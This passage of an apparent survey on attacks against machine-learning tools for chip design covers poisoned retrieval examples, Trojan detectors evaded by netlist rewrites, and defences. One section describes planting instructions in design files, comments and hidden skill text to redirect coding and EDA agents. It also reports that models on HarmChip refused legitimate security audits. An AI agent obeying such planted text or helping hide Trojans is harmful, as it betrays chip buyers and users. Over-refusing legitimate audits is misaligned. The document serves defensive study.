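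### Poisoned examples in a retrieval database

An attacker can influence a model trained on clean data through the material in its prompt. Many code assistants search a database for examples similar to the request and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Knechtel and colleagues describe hardware tools that use retrieval to write assertions (conditions that a circuit must satisfy) and to optimise code. If someone adds bad examples to the database, the model may copy them even though its weights have not changed.

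*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that, in software, a single poisoned example could leave about 48% of CodeLlama's generated code vulnerable. Models also generate vulnerable code without an attacker, so the poisoning may not have caused all of it. For another model, raising the number of poisoned examples from zero to nine barely changed how similar its output was to the correct code, so a company that monitored only general code quality would miss the attack.

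*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) uses a better control. Its experiment adds 85 vulnerable pieces of code to a database of 12,053 corrected ones, or 0.7% of the total. A comparison run adds safe versions of the same code instead, so any difference between the runs comes from the vulnerabilities and not from more relevant examples. A hardware version could use pairs of Verilog modules with and without a Trojan, but no such test appears to exist.

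Neither of the 2026 defences was designed for an attack that poisons the retrieval database. RTLGuard repairs the model's weights, which this attack leaves clean. Semantic Consensus Decoding might work if the second reading left out the retrieved examples as well as the adjectives, but the model would then lose retrieval's help whenever the two readings differed. It would be easier for a company to restrict who may add to the database and record where each example came from.

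### Instructions planted in design files

Attackers can also exploit the design agents that vendors introduced in 2026, which read many files and can run tools. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a file and the agent follows it as if the user had written it. A company selling a design block could hide an instruction in a comment or in the block's documentation, without access to the model or its training data.

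*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) lists two related threats to design tools: malicious DRC rule sets, which could make a bad layout appear legal, and commands injected into the scripts that agents pass to tools. The survey recommends generating scripts that people can audit and using deterministic checkers. It gives no attack success rates, and no published study appears to have measured the effect of planted instructions on an EDA agent.

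The closest evidence for EDA agents comes from tests of general coding agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that Maloyan and colleagues tested products including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor and found attack success rates of 50% to 80%. In Copilot, text in project files could make the agent run arbitrary commands during routine work. Newer versions may resist these attacks better, but an EDA agent has the same basic weakness whenever it reads a supplier's files and can run commands.

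*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose format could be adapted to test EDA agents. It had 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents, with instructions planted in places an attacker could plausibly control, such as comments and configuration files. Each scenario specified an innocent task, where the text would be planted, a harmful action and the criteria for success. For an EDA agent, the task might be to connect a purchased block, and the harmful action might be to switch off a design rule.

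Researchers have tested adding a warning to the agent's standing instructions as a defence. *When Skills Lie* (2026) examines comments hidden in a "skill", a file that tells an agent how to do a particular job. A person viewing the formatted page cannot see the comments, but the model receives them. Without a defence, the hidden text influenced the models' actions. When the standing instructions forbade sensitive actions, the models stopped making the malicious tool calls and reported the suspicious text. The test was narrow, and an attacker who knew about the warning could disguise the harmful action as routine work.

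Models often miss attacks on hardware designs when the request is disguised. Knechtel and colleagues describe HarmChip, a benchmark of harmful hardware requests. Models tested on it refused legitimate security audits that mentioned Trojans but complied with attacks phrased as ordinary optimisation. A warning that relies on the model recognising harm would probably fail in the same way. Restricting the agent's permissions does not rely on that recognition, because an agent that cannot edit the design rules cannot switch one off even if a comment contains an instruction to do so.

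## Combining models and rejecting uncertain inputs

The defences described so far mostly try to make a single model more reliable. A company can also train several models and let them vote, so that an attacker has to fool most of them. Or it can have a model decline inputs that it is unsure of or that look unlike its training data, and pass them to a slower tool or an engineer. Semantic Consensus Decoding, which compares two readings of a request, is related to both ideas. Few of the voting or rejecting detectors proposed for chip design have been tested against an attacker, and the accuracy of one that was fell from 99.9% to 49.2%.

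### What a three-model vote gains

Suppose three hotspot detectors each miss an attacked hotspot with probability p, and their errors are independent. A majority vote misses the hotspot if at least two detectors do, which has probability

3p² (1 − p) + p³

If three detectors each miss 20% of attacked hotspots and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 10.4%, about half as many as one detector. If each misses 10%, the vote misses 2.8%. But if the same clips fool all three detectors, a 20% miss rate stays at 20%, and tripling the computing brings no improvement.

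Voting misses more than a single detector does once each detector's miss rate, p, exceeds 50%. At 80%, the vote misses 89.6%. Flagging a clip if any detector does would miss only 51.2%, but it would also increase false alarms. Three independent detectors that each flag 28% of harmless clips, as the networks in the first SRAF attack did, would together flag 1 − 0.72³, or 63%.

### Whether one attack fools several models

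Transferability is the tendency of an input made to fool one model to fool others. Xie and colleagues attribute it to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well but are easily disrupted. Models trained on similar data can learn the same non-robust features and be fooled by the same inputs. *Adversarial Attack Resilient ML-Assisted Golden Free Approach for Hardware Trojan Detection*, the study of detectors for finished chips, assumes an attacker who relies on transferability. The attacker cannot see the buyer's detector, so they train a substitute on public data or simulations and adjust the Trojan's design until it fools the substitute.

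The best evidence on hotspot detectors is more encouraging. Of the SRAF clips that fooled one of Liu and colleagues' networks, only 10.5% fooled either of two others, so a majority vote of the three would have flagged 89.5%. However, the attack targeted only one network. An attacker who knew about the vote could insert the bars that most reduce the combined loss of all three, using roughly three times the computation per step. Liu and colleagues did not test this attack.

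The vote among three detectors, each trained on a different design team's layouts, worked against poisoning because only one detector was trained on poisoned data. An evasion attack is not limited to one detector, because all three examine the same altered clip.

### A boosted Trojan detector under attack

In *Hardware Trojan Detection using Shapley Ensemble Boosting*, Pan and Mishra (2023) attacked a detector made of many small decision trees with equal votes. Boosting trains the trees one after another and gives each new tree more of the circuits that earlier trees got wrong. Training also uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features, to choose the features for later trees. The 55 candidate features are mostly the structural counts that R-HTDetector uses, plus a few others such as the change in power during simulation.

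Pan and Mishra used Nozawa and colleagues' small netlist changes as the attack. They compared their detector with a random forest (also a vote of decision trees), a convolutional network, and a method that learns to generate tests for Trojans. The table gives accuracy.

| | Random forest | Convolutional network | Test generation | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.3% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 99.9% |
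| Under attack | 44.3% | 33.1% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| After retraining on attacked circuits | 73.3% | 84.9% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Extra time for retraining | 1,500 s | 2,677 s | 10,926 s | 108 s |

Both voting systems did better under attack than the convolutional network, but neither was usable. The boosted trees may have failed together because they relied on the same information. In the examples that Pan and Mishra analysed, about eight features accounted for nearly all of the prediction, so an attacker needed to change only a few values.

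The attack also halved the accuracy of the test-generation method, which is strange because a test that activates a Trojan should still activate it after the Trojan's gates are swapped for equivalent ones. Pan and Mishra do not explain this result, so the size of the other drops in accuracy is a little less certain too.

The recovery to 98.0% came from adversarial training, which helped all four methods, not from the vote. Pan and Mishra say retraining added one new tree aimed at the attacked circuits. But with equal votes, one tree can change the verdict only where the others are almost evenly split, so it is hard to see how the new tree corrected nearly half of all verdicts. They do not report attacking the retrained detector again, and accept that new attacks would require further retraining.

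The chip-measurement detector from Wright State University is another ensemble tested on altered inputs, built with a boosting method called AdaBoost. Because it also used adversarial training, its results do not show how much the voting contributed.

Other ensembles have results only for ordinary Trojans. *Ensemble-Learning-Based Hardware Trojans Detection Method by Detecting the Trigger Nets* (2019) uses several models, each of which flags the nets it rates most suspicious. It reports an average true positive rate of 88% and a true negative rate of 90%, but these rates are weak evidence of how well the method would detect a Trojan rebuilt to evade the models.

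### Rejecting low-confidence predictions

Most classifiers output a probability, so the simplest form of rejection is to set aside predictions near the threshold. For a hotspot detector used as a filter, this is the same as lowering the threshold. Suppose the detector flags clips at 0.5 and the company treats everything between 0.3 and 0.7 as uncertain. Clips above 0.5 already go to simulation, so the only change is that clips between 0.3 and 0.5 now go there too.

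This would catch many clips from the original SRAF attack, which stops as soon as the probability falls to 0.5. But an attacker who knew the new limit would keep adding bars until the probability fell below 0.3. The company would also simulate more harmless clips, even when no one was attacking. Xie and colleagues add that many EDA models estimate a quantity instead of choosing a class, so they have no obvious confidence value to threshold.

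### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2023), in *Risk-Aware and Explainable Framework for Ensuring Guaranteed Coverage*, applied it to Trojan detection in a system called PALETTE. It can wrap around any classifier. The defender sets aside some labelled circuits for calibration and computes a score for how unusual each one looks for its class. A new circuit then gets a p-value for every possible label k:

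p_k = (calibration circuits of class k at least as unusual as the new one) / (all calibration circuits of class k)

The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level α. PALETTE's calibration data include 33 original Trojans. If two of them look at least as unusual as the new circuit, its p-value for "Trojan" is 2/33, or 0.06, and the label stays in the set at α = 0.05. If only one does, the p-value is 0.03 and the label drops out. A set with several labels means the method cannot distinguish between them. An empty set means the circuit resembles none of the classes, and PALETTE passes it to an engineer.

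The guarantee is that the set C(x) contains the true label y with probability

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

On ordinary test data with α = 0.05, the prediction sets missed the true label 4.9% of the time, within the 5% limit. They contained 1.04 labels on average, so most contained a single label.

However, the guarantee covers the whole set, not the most likely label in it. One circuit had p-values of 0.114 for "Trojan-free", 0.053 for "Trojan" and 0.119 for "evolved Trojan". All three labels stayed in the set, so it did not narrow down the circuit's class. PALETTE still reported an evolved Trojan with a confidence of 0.886, and Vishwakarma and Rezaei describe that answer as having a 95% detection guarantee.

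The 95% guarantee also applies to only one circuit at a time. A corollary in the paper extends it to any number of circuits at once, but the proof gives only 1 − nα for n circuits. With α = 0.05, that is 50% for a chip with ten purchased blocks and zero for a chip with 20.

### Why the guarantee lapses under attack

The proof assumes that the new circuit comes from the same distribution as the calibration circuits. Under this assumption, a new Trojan is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration Trojans when they are ordered from most to least typical. It therefore has about a 5% chance of falling among the most unusual 5%, where the method excludes its correct label.

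An attacker can write many versions of a Trojan and deliver one that the detector doesn't label "Trojan". If a seller writes 100 versions, and each independently has a 5% chance of losing that label, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Real versions would not be independent, and some would produce an empty set and go to an engineer. But a seller who can query the detector can also search for versions with a low p-value for "Trojan" and a high one for "Trojan-free", which is much more efficient than guessing.

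Vishwakarma and Rezaei say their coverage is valid under covariate shift, meaning a change in which inputs are common. Conformal methods can correct for such a shift if the defender knows how much more or less likely each kind of input has become, but a defender doesn't know this when an attacker chooses the inputs.

PALETTE's evolved Trojans don't show how the detector would perform against an attacker either. A generative network produced them from existing data, and nobody chose the ones in the test set to defeat the detector. The detector had also seen many examples from the same generator, with 308 in the training set and 117 in the calibration set.

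*Uncertainty-Aware Hardware Trojan Detection Using Multimodal Deep Learning* (Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2024) describes NOODLE, a later system by the same researchers that uses conformal p-values to combine models. NOODLE turns each RTL file into a graph and a table of features, and gives each to a convolutional network. The researchers measured the results by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a Trojan, 0 for none), where lower is better. The graph alone scored 0.1798 and the table alone 0.1913. Combining the two before classification lowered the score to 0.1685, and combining their separate results lowered it to 0.1589.

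That is a modest gain on 109 test circuits. NOODLE was also not well calibrated, meaning its probabilities did not match how often Trojans occurred. The researchers attributed this to the shortage of Trojan examples. They tested NOODLE only on ordinary data. Using two representations might make an attack harder, because a change that hides the Trojan in the graph could expose it in the table. But both representations come from the same file, so an attacker can rewrite the code and check the effect on both at once.

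### Rejecting unfamiliar designs

Xie and colleagues suggest measuring how similar each new input is to the training data, and refusing to predict, or at least warning the user, when the similarity is too low. They were more concerned about ordinary prediction errors than about attacks. A congestion model that scored 0.83 on average scored below 0.70 on a few designs, and engineers would not notice the drop without running the slow tools that the model is meant to replace.

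To see whether they could measure similarity, they projected layouts onto a plane with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Layouts of the same design formed tight clusters, and designs from the same benchmark lay near each other. Designs containing macros (ready-made blocks) were far from most others.

This is a problem for defenders because companies regularly design new chips, and a genuinely new design will lie far from the training data, just as a strange attack might. If the filter rejects these designs, engineers can't use the model on new work. Many attacks, by contrast, change a familiar design only slightly. The SRAF and gate-moving attacks, for example, could succeed by changing 1% of a design or less. A similarity filter would probably accept designs altered this way while rejecting legitimate new ones, although Xie and colleagues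 did not test a filter on either.

Similarity is also an uncertain guide to accuracy. Xie and colleagues trained models to predict design-rule violations and grouped the designs by size. A model trained only on medium designs scored 71.3 on large ones. Adding small designs to the training data lowered the score to 64.9, and adding large designs as well brought it back only to 71.0. They concluded that several specialised models, each used on the designs it suits, could beat one general model. That may well improve accuracy, but unlike in a vote, only one model judges each design, so an attacker still needs to fool only that model.

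### Looking for outliers in training data

A defender can also reject inputs before training, if the poisoned examples can be found and then removed or corrected. This works when the attacker has falsified the labels. Sharma, Sharma and Pattanaik (2022), in *A CatBoost Based Approach to Detect Label Flipping Poisoning Attack*, studied an attacker who relabels some of the nets used to train a Trojan detector, choosing the ones that do most damage. Their defence uses a boosted ensemble to find training examples with a suspicious influence on the model, then compares each with its nearest neighbours and restores the label. The comparison helps because a Trojan net labelled as normal still has the features of a Trojan, so its label differs from those of similar nets. The defence identified the flipped labels with about 99% accuracy on average.

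The insider's clean-label poisoning of hotspot detectors creates no such contradiction. In both *Bias Busters* and their earlier study, Liu and colleagues plotted the detector's inputs and found poisoned and clean clips mixed together, which they took as a hint that outlier detection or simple sanity checks would have difficulty cleaning the data.

The number of poisoned clips makes them even harder to find. Outlier detection works best when bad examples are rare, but in *Bias Busters* poisoned clips made up about 10% of the non-hotspots in the training set. With so many similar examples, an outlier detector could easily treat the trigger as normal for the company's layouts. A filter strict enough to remove the poisoned clips might also discard the rare clean patterns that a hotspot detector most needs to learn.

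## Checking designs with rules, simulation and equivalence proofs

Statistical filters flag designs that look unusual. Chip designers can also check many of a design's properties directly, while image-recognition researchers have no comparable tool for checking what a photograph shows. Design-rule checking (DRC) measures the shapes in a layout, lithography simulation computes how they will print, an equivalence proof compares two circuits on every possible input, and functional tests run a circuit on some inputs. Simulation can expose hotspots that an attacker has hidden from a detector, but a company that simulates every layout clip no longer needs the detector. None of these four checks reliably finds a Trojan in a purchased block.

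### Why design rules do not stop the attacks

A company can run DRC on every layout before passing it to a hotspot detector. This blocks attacks that add faint noise, but not the published SRAF attack. The search by Liu and colleagues assigns an infinite loss to any position that would break a spacing rule, so it never selects one. The insider who poisons training data also discards every clip that fails DRC.

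Tighter rules would not help much, because a hotspot is by definition a pattern that obeys the rules and still prints badly. But rules do narrow the attacker's choices. For example, a check for overlapping gates would reject some of Holtz and Cheng's altered placements. A company could also use a rule to allow SRAFs only where its own software would have put them, but deleting the seller's SRAFs and generating new ones would be simpler.

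### Why simulation finds what the detector misses

A simulator computes the printed image from the optics and the shapes, so it does not use the learned features that the SRAF attack exploits in the detector. To get a clip past the simulator, the attacker has to make it print well, which removes the defect. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, simulation therefore still identified as hotspots most of the clips that had fooled the detectors.

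The simulator can be wrong about a real chip, although it could not have been wrong in those tests, because the same simulation had defined which clips were hotspots. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* that the simplified mask models in common use are gradually becoming inaccurate for processes below 2 nm. The newest machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light, also deliver so few photons that random variation affects the result. An attacker might look for patterns that pass simulation but print badly, although the SRAF attack does not attempt this.

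Computing time is the main obstacle to simulating every clip. One square centimetre of a single layer contains 25 million clips of the size that Liu and colleagues used. At 0.9 seconds per clip, the preparation time in *Bias Busters*, simulating them all would take about 260 days on one processor thread. If a detector flags 2% of the clips and only those are simulated, the time falls to about five days.

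Faster simulation would reduce a detector's speed advantage. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA and the research centre IMEC, report that NVIDIA's cuLitho software runs up to 57 times faster on graphics processors than production software does on ordinary processors. If hotspot simulation gained as much, the 260 days would shrink to less than five, and a detector that was 100 times faster than simulation would be less than twice as fast. But the 57-fold figure is for mask correction and comes from the vendor. Wccftech's *TSMC Now Pays Its Biggest Customer NVIDIA* includes a company statement that cuLitho improves cost-effectiveness or cycle time by 20% to 50% at the chip manufacturer TSMC. A gain of that size would let a defender simulate somewhat more clips, but not all of them.

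### Spot checks on accepted clips

A compromise is to simulate a random sample of the clips that the detector accepts. Suppose it accepts 10,000 clips, 20 of which are hidden hotspots, and the company simulates 5% of them, or 500. Each hidden hotspot has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With only one hidden hotspot, the chance is 5%. The table gives the chance of catching at least one for other cases.

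| Hidden hotspots | 1% simulated | 5% simulated | 20% simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Spot checks work against a seller with many defects to hide, but not against one who needs to hide only a single serious defect. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20 hidden hotspots, the company must simulate about 14% of the accepted clips. If only five hotspots are hidden, it must simulate 45% to have the same chance.

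These odds depend on the share of clips simulated, so a larger layout needs more simulations for the same protection. In the earlier example of a million clips and a true negative rate of 98%, the detector sends about 21,000 clips to simulation. A 5% spot check adds about 49,000, which more than triples the number of simulations. Published comparisons of detectors can leave out these extra simulations. For example, *Bridging the Gap Between Layout Pattern Sampling and Hotspot Detection* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) counts only the training clips and the false alarms as simulation overhead.

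At least part of the sample has to be random. Yang and colleagues choose training clips by starting with those that have the highest predicted probability of being hotspots. The same rule would work well as a spot check against the original SRAF attack, which leaves its clips just below the threshold, so they would be among the first simulated. But an attacker who expected the rule could add more bars to lower the clips' predicted probability further. A company could split its simulations between this rule and a random draw, which an attacker cannot influence.

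Simulating each repeated pattern only once would also save time. Yang and colleagues describe flows that group similar clips, simulate one representative and give its label to the whole group. This is safe if the clips are identical, but with looser grouping, a clip with one extra bar could be labelled harmless without being simulated.

Finding a hotspot in the sample does not prove that the seller cheated. Network A missed 29% of hotspots without any attack, so an honest block with 69 hotspots would also leave about 20 among the accepted clips. The flagged clips help to distinguish the two cases. In the honest block, the detector would flag the other 49 hotspots, and the buyer would confirm them by simulation. If the sample contains a hotspot but simulation confirms few or none of the flagged clips, an attack is much more likely. In either case, the buyer has a good reason to simulate the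 whole block.

Spot checks may also deter sellers who do repeat business. If every buyer simulates 5% of the accepted clips, a seller who delivers ten blocks, each with five hidden hotspots, has a 92% chance of being caught at least once.

### What an equivalence proof covers

Logical equivalence checking compares a circuit with a reference version. The tool feeds the same inputs to both circuits, pairs their outputs, and connects each pair to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. A solver searches for any input that makes one of these gates output 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits compute the same function. When the circuits contain storage elements, the tool usually pairs the storage elements too and compares the logic between them.

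An equivalence proof covers every input, unlike a test, so it can expose a Trojan with an extremely rare trigger, provided the reference design does not contain it too. This makes the proof useful against someone who tampers with a netlist after the company has approved the RTL.

Equivalence checking offers no protection against a functionally equivalent rewrite, because the attacker uses only changes that pass the check. Before querying the detector, *NetDeTox* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) rejects any rewrite that changes the circuit's function. *AttackGNN* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2024) makes its changes with synthesis tools that preserve the function. An equivalence checker would correctly pass the rewritten circuit, even though the rewrite changes the learned detector's answer.

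Equivalence checking also misses a Trojan in the reference design. If a seller writes the Trojan into the RTL and synthesises the netlist from it, the two match. The buyer would need an independent version of the block to compare against, but a buyer who had one would have little reason to buy the block.

The same problem affects generated code. Knechtel and colleagues describe VeriThoughts, a code-writing system that uses formal verification to check its answers for consistency. If a poisoned model writes the same Trojan into two answers, a proof that they are equivalent will not reveal it. Comparing answers from two unrelated models would be a better test, but an English request usually leaves some details open, so two correct circuits may behave differently.

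An attacker can also exploit those open details. Many circuits contain a state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states, and its specification may leave some transitions undefined. Synthesis tools use this freedom to make the circuit smaller. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) explains that an attacker can use such a transition to trigger a Trojan. A checker that allows any behaviour where the specification is undefined would accept the altered circuit. The paper's method instead explores the circuit's possible executions using symbolic values in place of specific inputs. If synthesis has restructured the state machine, this analysis has to run on the netlist, which takes longer.

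### Functional tests and rarely used logic

Functional tests find circuits that malfunction in ordinary use, but they seldom activate a Trojan with a rare trigger. Gohil and colleagues built a Trojan that leaks the key of an encryption circuit after 2¹²⁸ encryptions. At a billion encryptions per second, a test would take about 10²² years to trigger it.

That Trojan would be equally useless to an attacker, who would have to wait just as long. A more practical one would respond to a particular 128-bit input, which the attacker could send at any time.

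Tests can still reveal which parts of a circuit they have not exercised. *Design for Assurance* (2023) builds a defence on this:

1. Synthesise the purchased block into lookup tables, small memories that store an output for every combination of inputs.
2. Run functional tests, and find signals that rarely switch and table entries that the tests never use.
3. Turn each observation into a claim, such as "this signal is always 0", and give it to a formal solver.
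4. If the claim is false, the solver returns an input that breaks it, which may be a Trojan's trigger.
5. Flip the unused entries in the table that produces a confirmed trigger, so that the Trojan can no longer activate.

This is closer to an exact check for Trojans than a learned detector, because the solver's counterexample is a fact about the circuit. Deciding whether that fact is suspicious still takes judgement, since legitimate circuits also contain logic that seldom runs, such as error handling, and flipping the entries for that logic would break it. A Trojan that leaks information continuously has no rare trigger to find.

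### Stripping and regenerating assist features

Normalisation converts each input to a standard form before the model processes it, so that the attacker's changes are lost. For a via layout, the buyer would delete the SRAF layer, generate new SRAFs from the vias with its own software, and run the detector on the result.

Regenerating the SRAFs is untested as a defense for layouts, but it should undo the attack completely under the conditions of the original experiment. Liu and colleagues generated the SRAFs with a commercial tool, Mentor Calibre, and the attack then added more without moving any vias. Running the same tool with the same settings should therefore restore the original clip, which the detector had flagged. Liu and colleagues mention that image researchers transform attacked inputs back into normal ones, but tested only retraining.

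Even with this approach, the detector would still miss the hotspots that it misses without an attack. It would also judge the layout with the buyer's SRAFs, so if the mask will use the seller's SRAFs instead, the buyer could pass a block whose real SRAFs cause defects.

An attacker could also switch to shapes that the buyer cannot delete, such as the printable ones that Liu and colleagues added to the 2012 contest clips. Software that regenerates SRAFs would not remove these shapes or an insider's metal trigger.

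Generating SRAFs for a whole block also takes computing time. Liu and colleagues cite a neural network that predicts where SRAFs should go. It might be faster, but an attacker could then look for via patterns that fool this network instead.

### Resynthesising netlists

The equivalent defence for a netlist is to run it through the buyer's own synthesis tool before scanning it. This can remove some Trojans, because synthesis deletes logic that has no effect on the outputs. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a Trojan that shifts data only to waste power. To keep such Trojans in the experiment, the researchers had to instruct Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, not to remove any user-defined signals or cells. Synthesis might well remove the hidden register in the tests of Semantic Consensus Decoding for the same reason.

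A Trojan that can change the outputs is part of the circuit's function, so correct synthesis preserves it. *Unleashing GHOST* (2024), which uses language models to write Trojans, measures success partly by the share that still work after synthesis. For these Trojans, resynthesis is meant to remove the disguise so that the detector can recognise them.

Whether it does so is doubtful, because synthesis can produce different results depending on the tool, its settings and the structure of the input. Gohil and colleagues used synthesis as the attack. Their program picks one of ten lists of permitted gate types and has the tool rebuild the circuit from those gates. One list, for example, excludes AND, OR, NAND and NOR gates with three or more inputs. They tested the program on TrojanSAINT, a graph network that marks the gates belonging to a Trojan and reportedly finds 98% of them. One rebuild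 was enough to defeat it on all 16 circuits.

"Defeat" here means that the average of the true positive and true negative rates fell below 50%. A detector that flags nothing or everything scores exactly 50%, so the result does not show how many Trojan gates stayed hidden. The program produced ten different successful versions of the encryption circuit. Since there are ten lists, every list probably worked, which would mean that TrojanSAINT recognised Trojans only in netlists synthesised much like its training data.

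A defender who resynthesises purchased blocks could therefore break the detector even if no attacker is involved. To avoid this, the defender would have to resynthesise the training netlists with the same tool and settings. For detectors that mark individual gates, the defender would also have to track which gates in each new training netlist came from the Trojan. Gohil and colleagues had to use a commercial tool for TrojanSAINT because the open-source tool ABC does not preserve gate names.

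*NetDeTox* provides indirect evidence that some disguises survive synthesis. Wang and colleagues synthesised their rewritten circuits with Yosys to measure their area, which should have returned to its original value if synthesis had restored the original structure. Circuits based on the small benchmark c432 often came out at about twice their original area, and one was 3.3 times as large. Circuits based on another small benchmark, c880, mostly stayed within a few percent, which could mean either that synthesis removed the changes or that they took up little space. Wang and colleagues do not report how much optimisation the Yosys run included, and they did not query the detectors again afterwards. None of their targets was a Trojan detector.

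A direct test would be fairly easy, because Gohil and colleagues have published their adversarial circuits. A researcher could resynthesise these and the original training circuits with the same fixed procedure, retrain the detector, and count how many Trojans it finds. Gohil and colleagues do not list resynthesis among possible countermeasures. Even a good result would apply only to sellers who did not expect resynthesis, since a seller with the same tool could search for a disguise that survives it.

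Resynthesis has an advantage over most defences because the company can check it exactly. An equivalence proof between the purchased netlist and the new one shows that resynthesis has not damaged the block. Like the detectors, the method needs a readable netlist.

### Which models have an exact check behind them

How much harm an attack does depends largely on what happens after the model gives its answer.

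| Model | Exact check | When the check can run | Likely harm from a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion predictor | Routing the design | Later in every project | Lost time and a worse placement |
| Voltage-drop predictor | Solving the circuit equations | Before manufacture | A late redesign |
| Hotspot detector | Lithography simulation | Before the masks are made | Payment for a bad block, or a late redesign |
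| Code-writing model | Equivalence proof | After generation, if a trusted reference exists | A hidden flaw in the chip if there is no reference |
| Trojan detector | None without a trusted copy | Never, in most purchases | A Trojan in the finished chip |

The congestion predictor needs the least protection because engineers have to route every chip and will eventually discover a wrong prediction. Xie and colleagues estimate that synthesising and laying out a design with over a million gates easily takes more than a day, so one bad prediction would waste about that much time. They also warn that undetected errors can lead to a much less optimised design or even a failed chip, so a later check helps only if the company runs it and has time to act on the result.

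Simulation only partly protects against hotspots hidden from a detector. If the manufacturer simulates the complete layout before making masks, it will find them, but the buyer may already have paid for the block and built a chip around it. If everyone relies on the detector to decide what to simulate, the defects can reach the wafer.

Even a Trojan detector's ordinary mistakes can go unnoticed. Gohil and colleagues tested the published detector GNN4TJ on 19 circuits with Trojans and 15 without, and it labelled all 34 as infected. They could recognise the 15 false alarms because they already knew which circuits were clean, but a buyer scanning an unfamiliar block would not know this.

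## Testing a defended model against an attacker who adapts

In most purchases, no exact check can confirm a Trojan detector's answer, so the buyer has to judge the detector by testing it. Replaying old attacks is a poor test, because a seller who learns that buyers have changed their detector will change the Trojan too. Sarihi, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) describe the Trojan problem as a continuous game between attackers and defenders. The tester designs an adaptive attack for the defended model, or at least reruns the attack against it. Few defences in chip design have faced an adaptive attack. In one such test, language models given the detector's scores more than doubled their evasion rate within three attempts.

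### Defences that only hid their gradients

Many attacks follow the model's gradient, so a defence can do well in tests by making the gradient useless without making the model any harder to fool. Suppose a detector rounds every input to a whole number before scoring it. Its gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, or who tries changes one at a time, will still find the model's weaknesses.

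*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine image defences from one conference relied on obfuscated gradients. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten methods of detecting attacked inputs by targeting the statistic that each one measured, and a later study broke thirteen more defences. *TriShieldRAG* concludes that the tester must know how the defence works and be free to change strategy in response.

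Newer defences still fail in this way. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied an image classifier that combines predictions made at several noisy resolutions. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 62% to 11% when the attacks were adaptive.

The same problem affects language models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against instructions planted in the material that an agent reads. Averaged over the defences, the best fixed attack on one model succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

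Some defences hold up against adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested several that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One only hid its gradients and was vulnerable to these attacks, but those that rebuilt highly realistic images lost little accuracy.

Gradients can also vanish by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks that read voting ballots and traced them to the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic. Researchers often look for five warning signs of hidden gradients, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that these signs do not cover every case. A black-box search on a hotspot detector avoids the problem because it does not use gradients, and neither do most attacks on netlists. The greater risk with netlists is that the tester tries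 too few kinds of change.

### What AttackGNN's 100% means

Gohil and colleagues rebuilt circuits from restricted sets of gates using AttackGNN, a reinforcement-learning program. It chooses a rewrite that preserves the circuit's function, queries the target network, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that lowered the network's performance. It needs only the network's outputs. Gohil and colleagues report 100% success against five networks but attacked only four.

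| Network | Task | Circuits attacked | Result that counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4IP | Recognise pirated designs | 31 | Similarity score below 0 |
| TrojanSAINT | Mark the gates of a Trojan | 16 | Average of true positive and true negative rates below 50% |
| GNN-RE | Identify what each gate is part of | 24 | Accuracy of 25% or less |
| OMLA | Recover the key of a locked circuit | 4 sets | Accuracy between 50% and 55% |
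| GNN4TJ | Recognise circuits that contain a Trojan | None | Not applicable |

GNN4TJ was left out because it labelled every circuit as infected, so an altered Trojan had almost no chance of passing as clean. Nine of the model's 15 false alarms were on circuits from its own training data.

The 100% means the program found at least one successful version of every circuit, not that every version succeeded. This is a reasonable measure for a dishonest seller, who needs only one successful version. The thresholds are also demanding, since random guessing among GNN-RE's five classes would score about 20%. But only the results for GNN4IP and TrojanSAINT are a problem for defenders. GNN-RE and OMLA help people copy or unlock circuits, so a designer might want to defeat them.

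The first version of AttackGNN chose among seven standard rewrites in an open-source synthesis tool, and it failed on most of the GNN4IP circuits. Gohil and colleagues then replaced the rewrites with the ten lists of permitted gates, and AttackGNN soon succeeded. If they had stopped after the first version, they might have concluded that GNN4IP was fairly robust.

The AttackGNN paper discusses three countermeasures but tests none. The first is adversarial training, which the paper says has known limits for graph networks. The second is detecting altered inputs, which it considers inapplicable because existing detectors look for a few added or deleted nodes and edges, while AttackGNN can rebuild the whole circuit. The third is certified robustness, which currently covers only the same kind of small edits.

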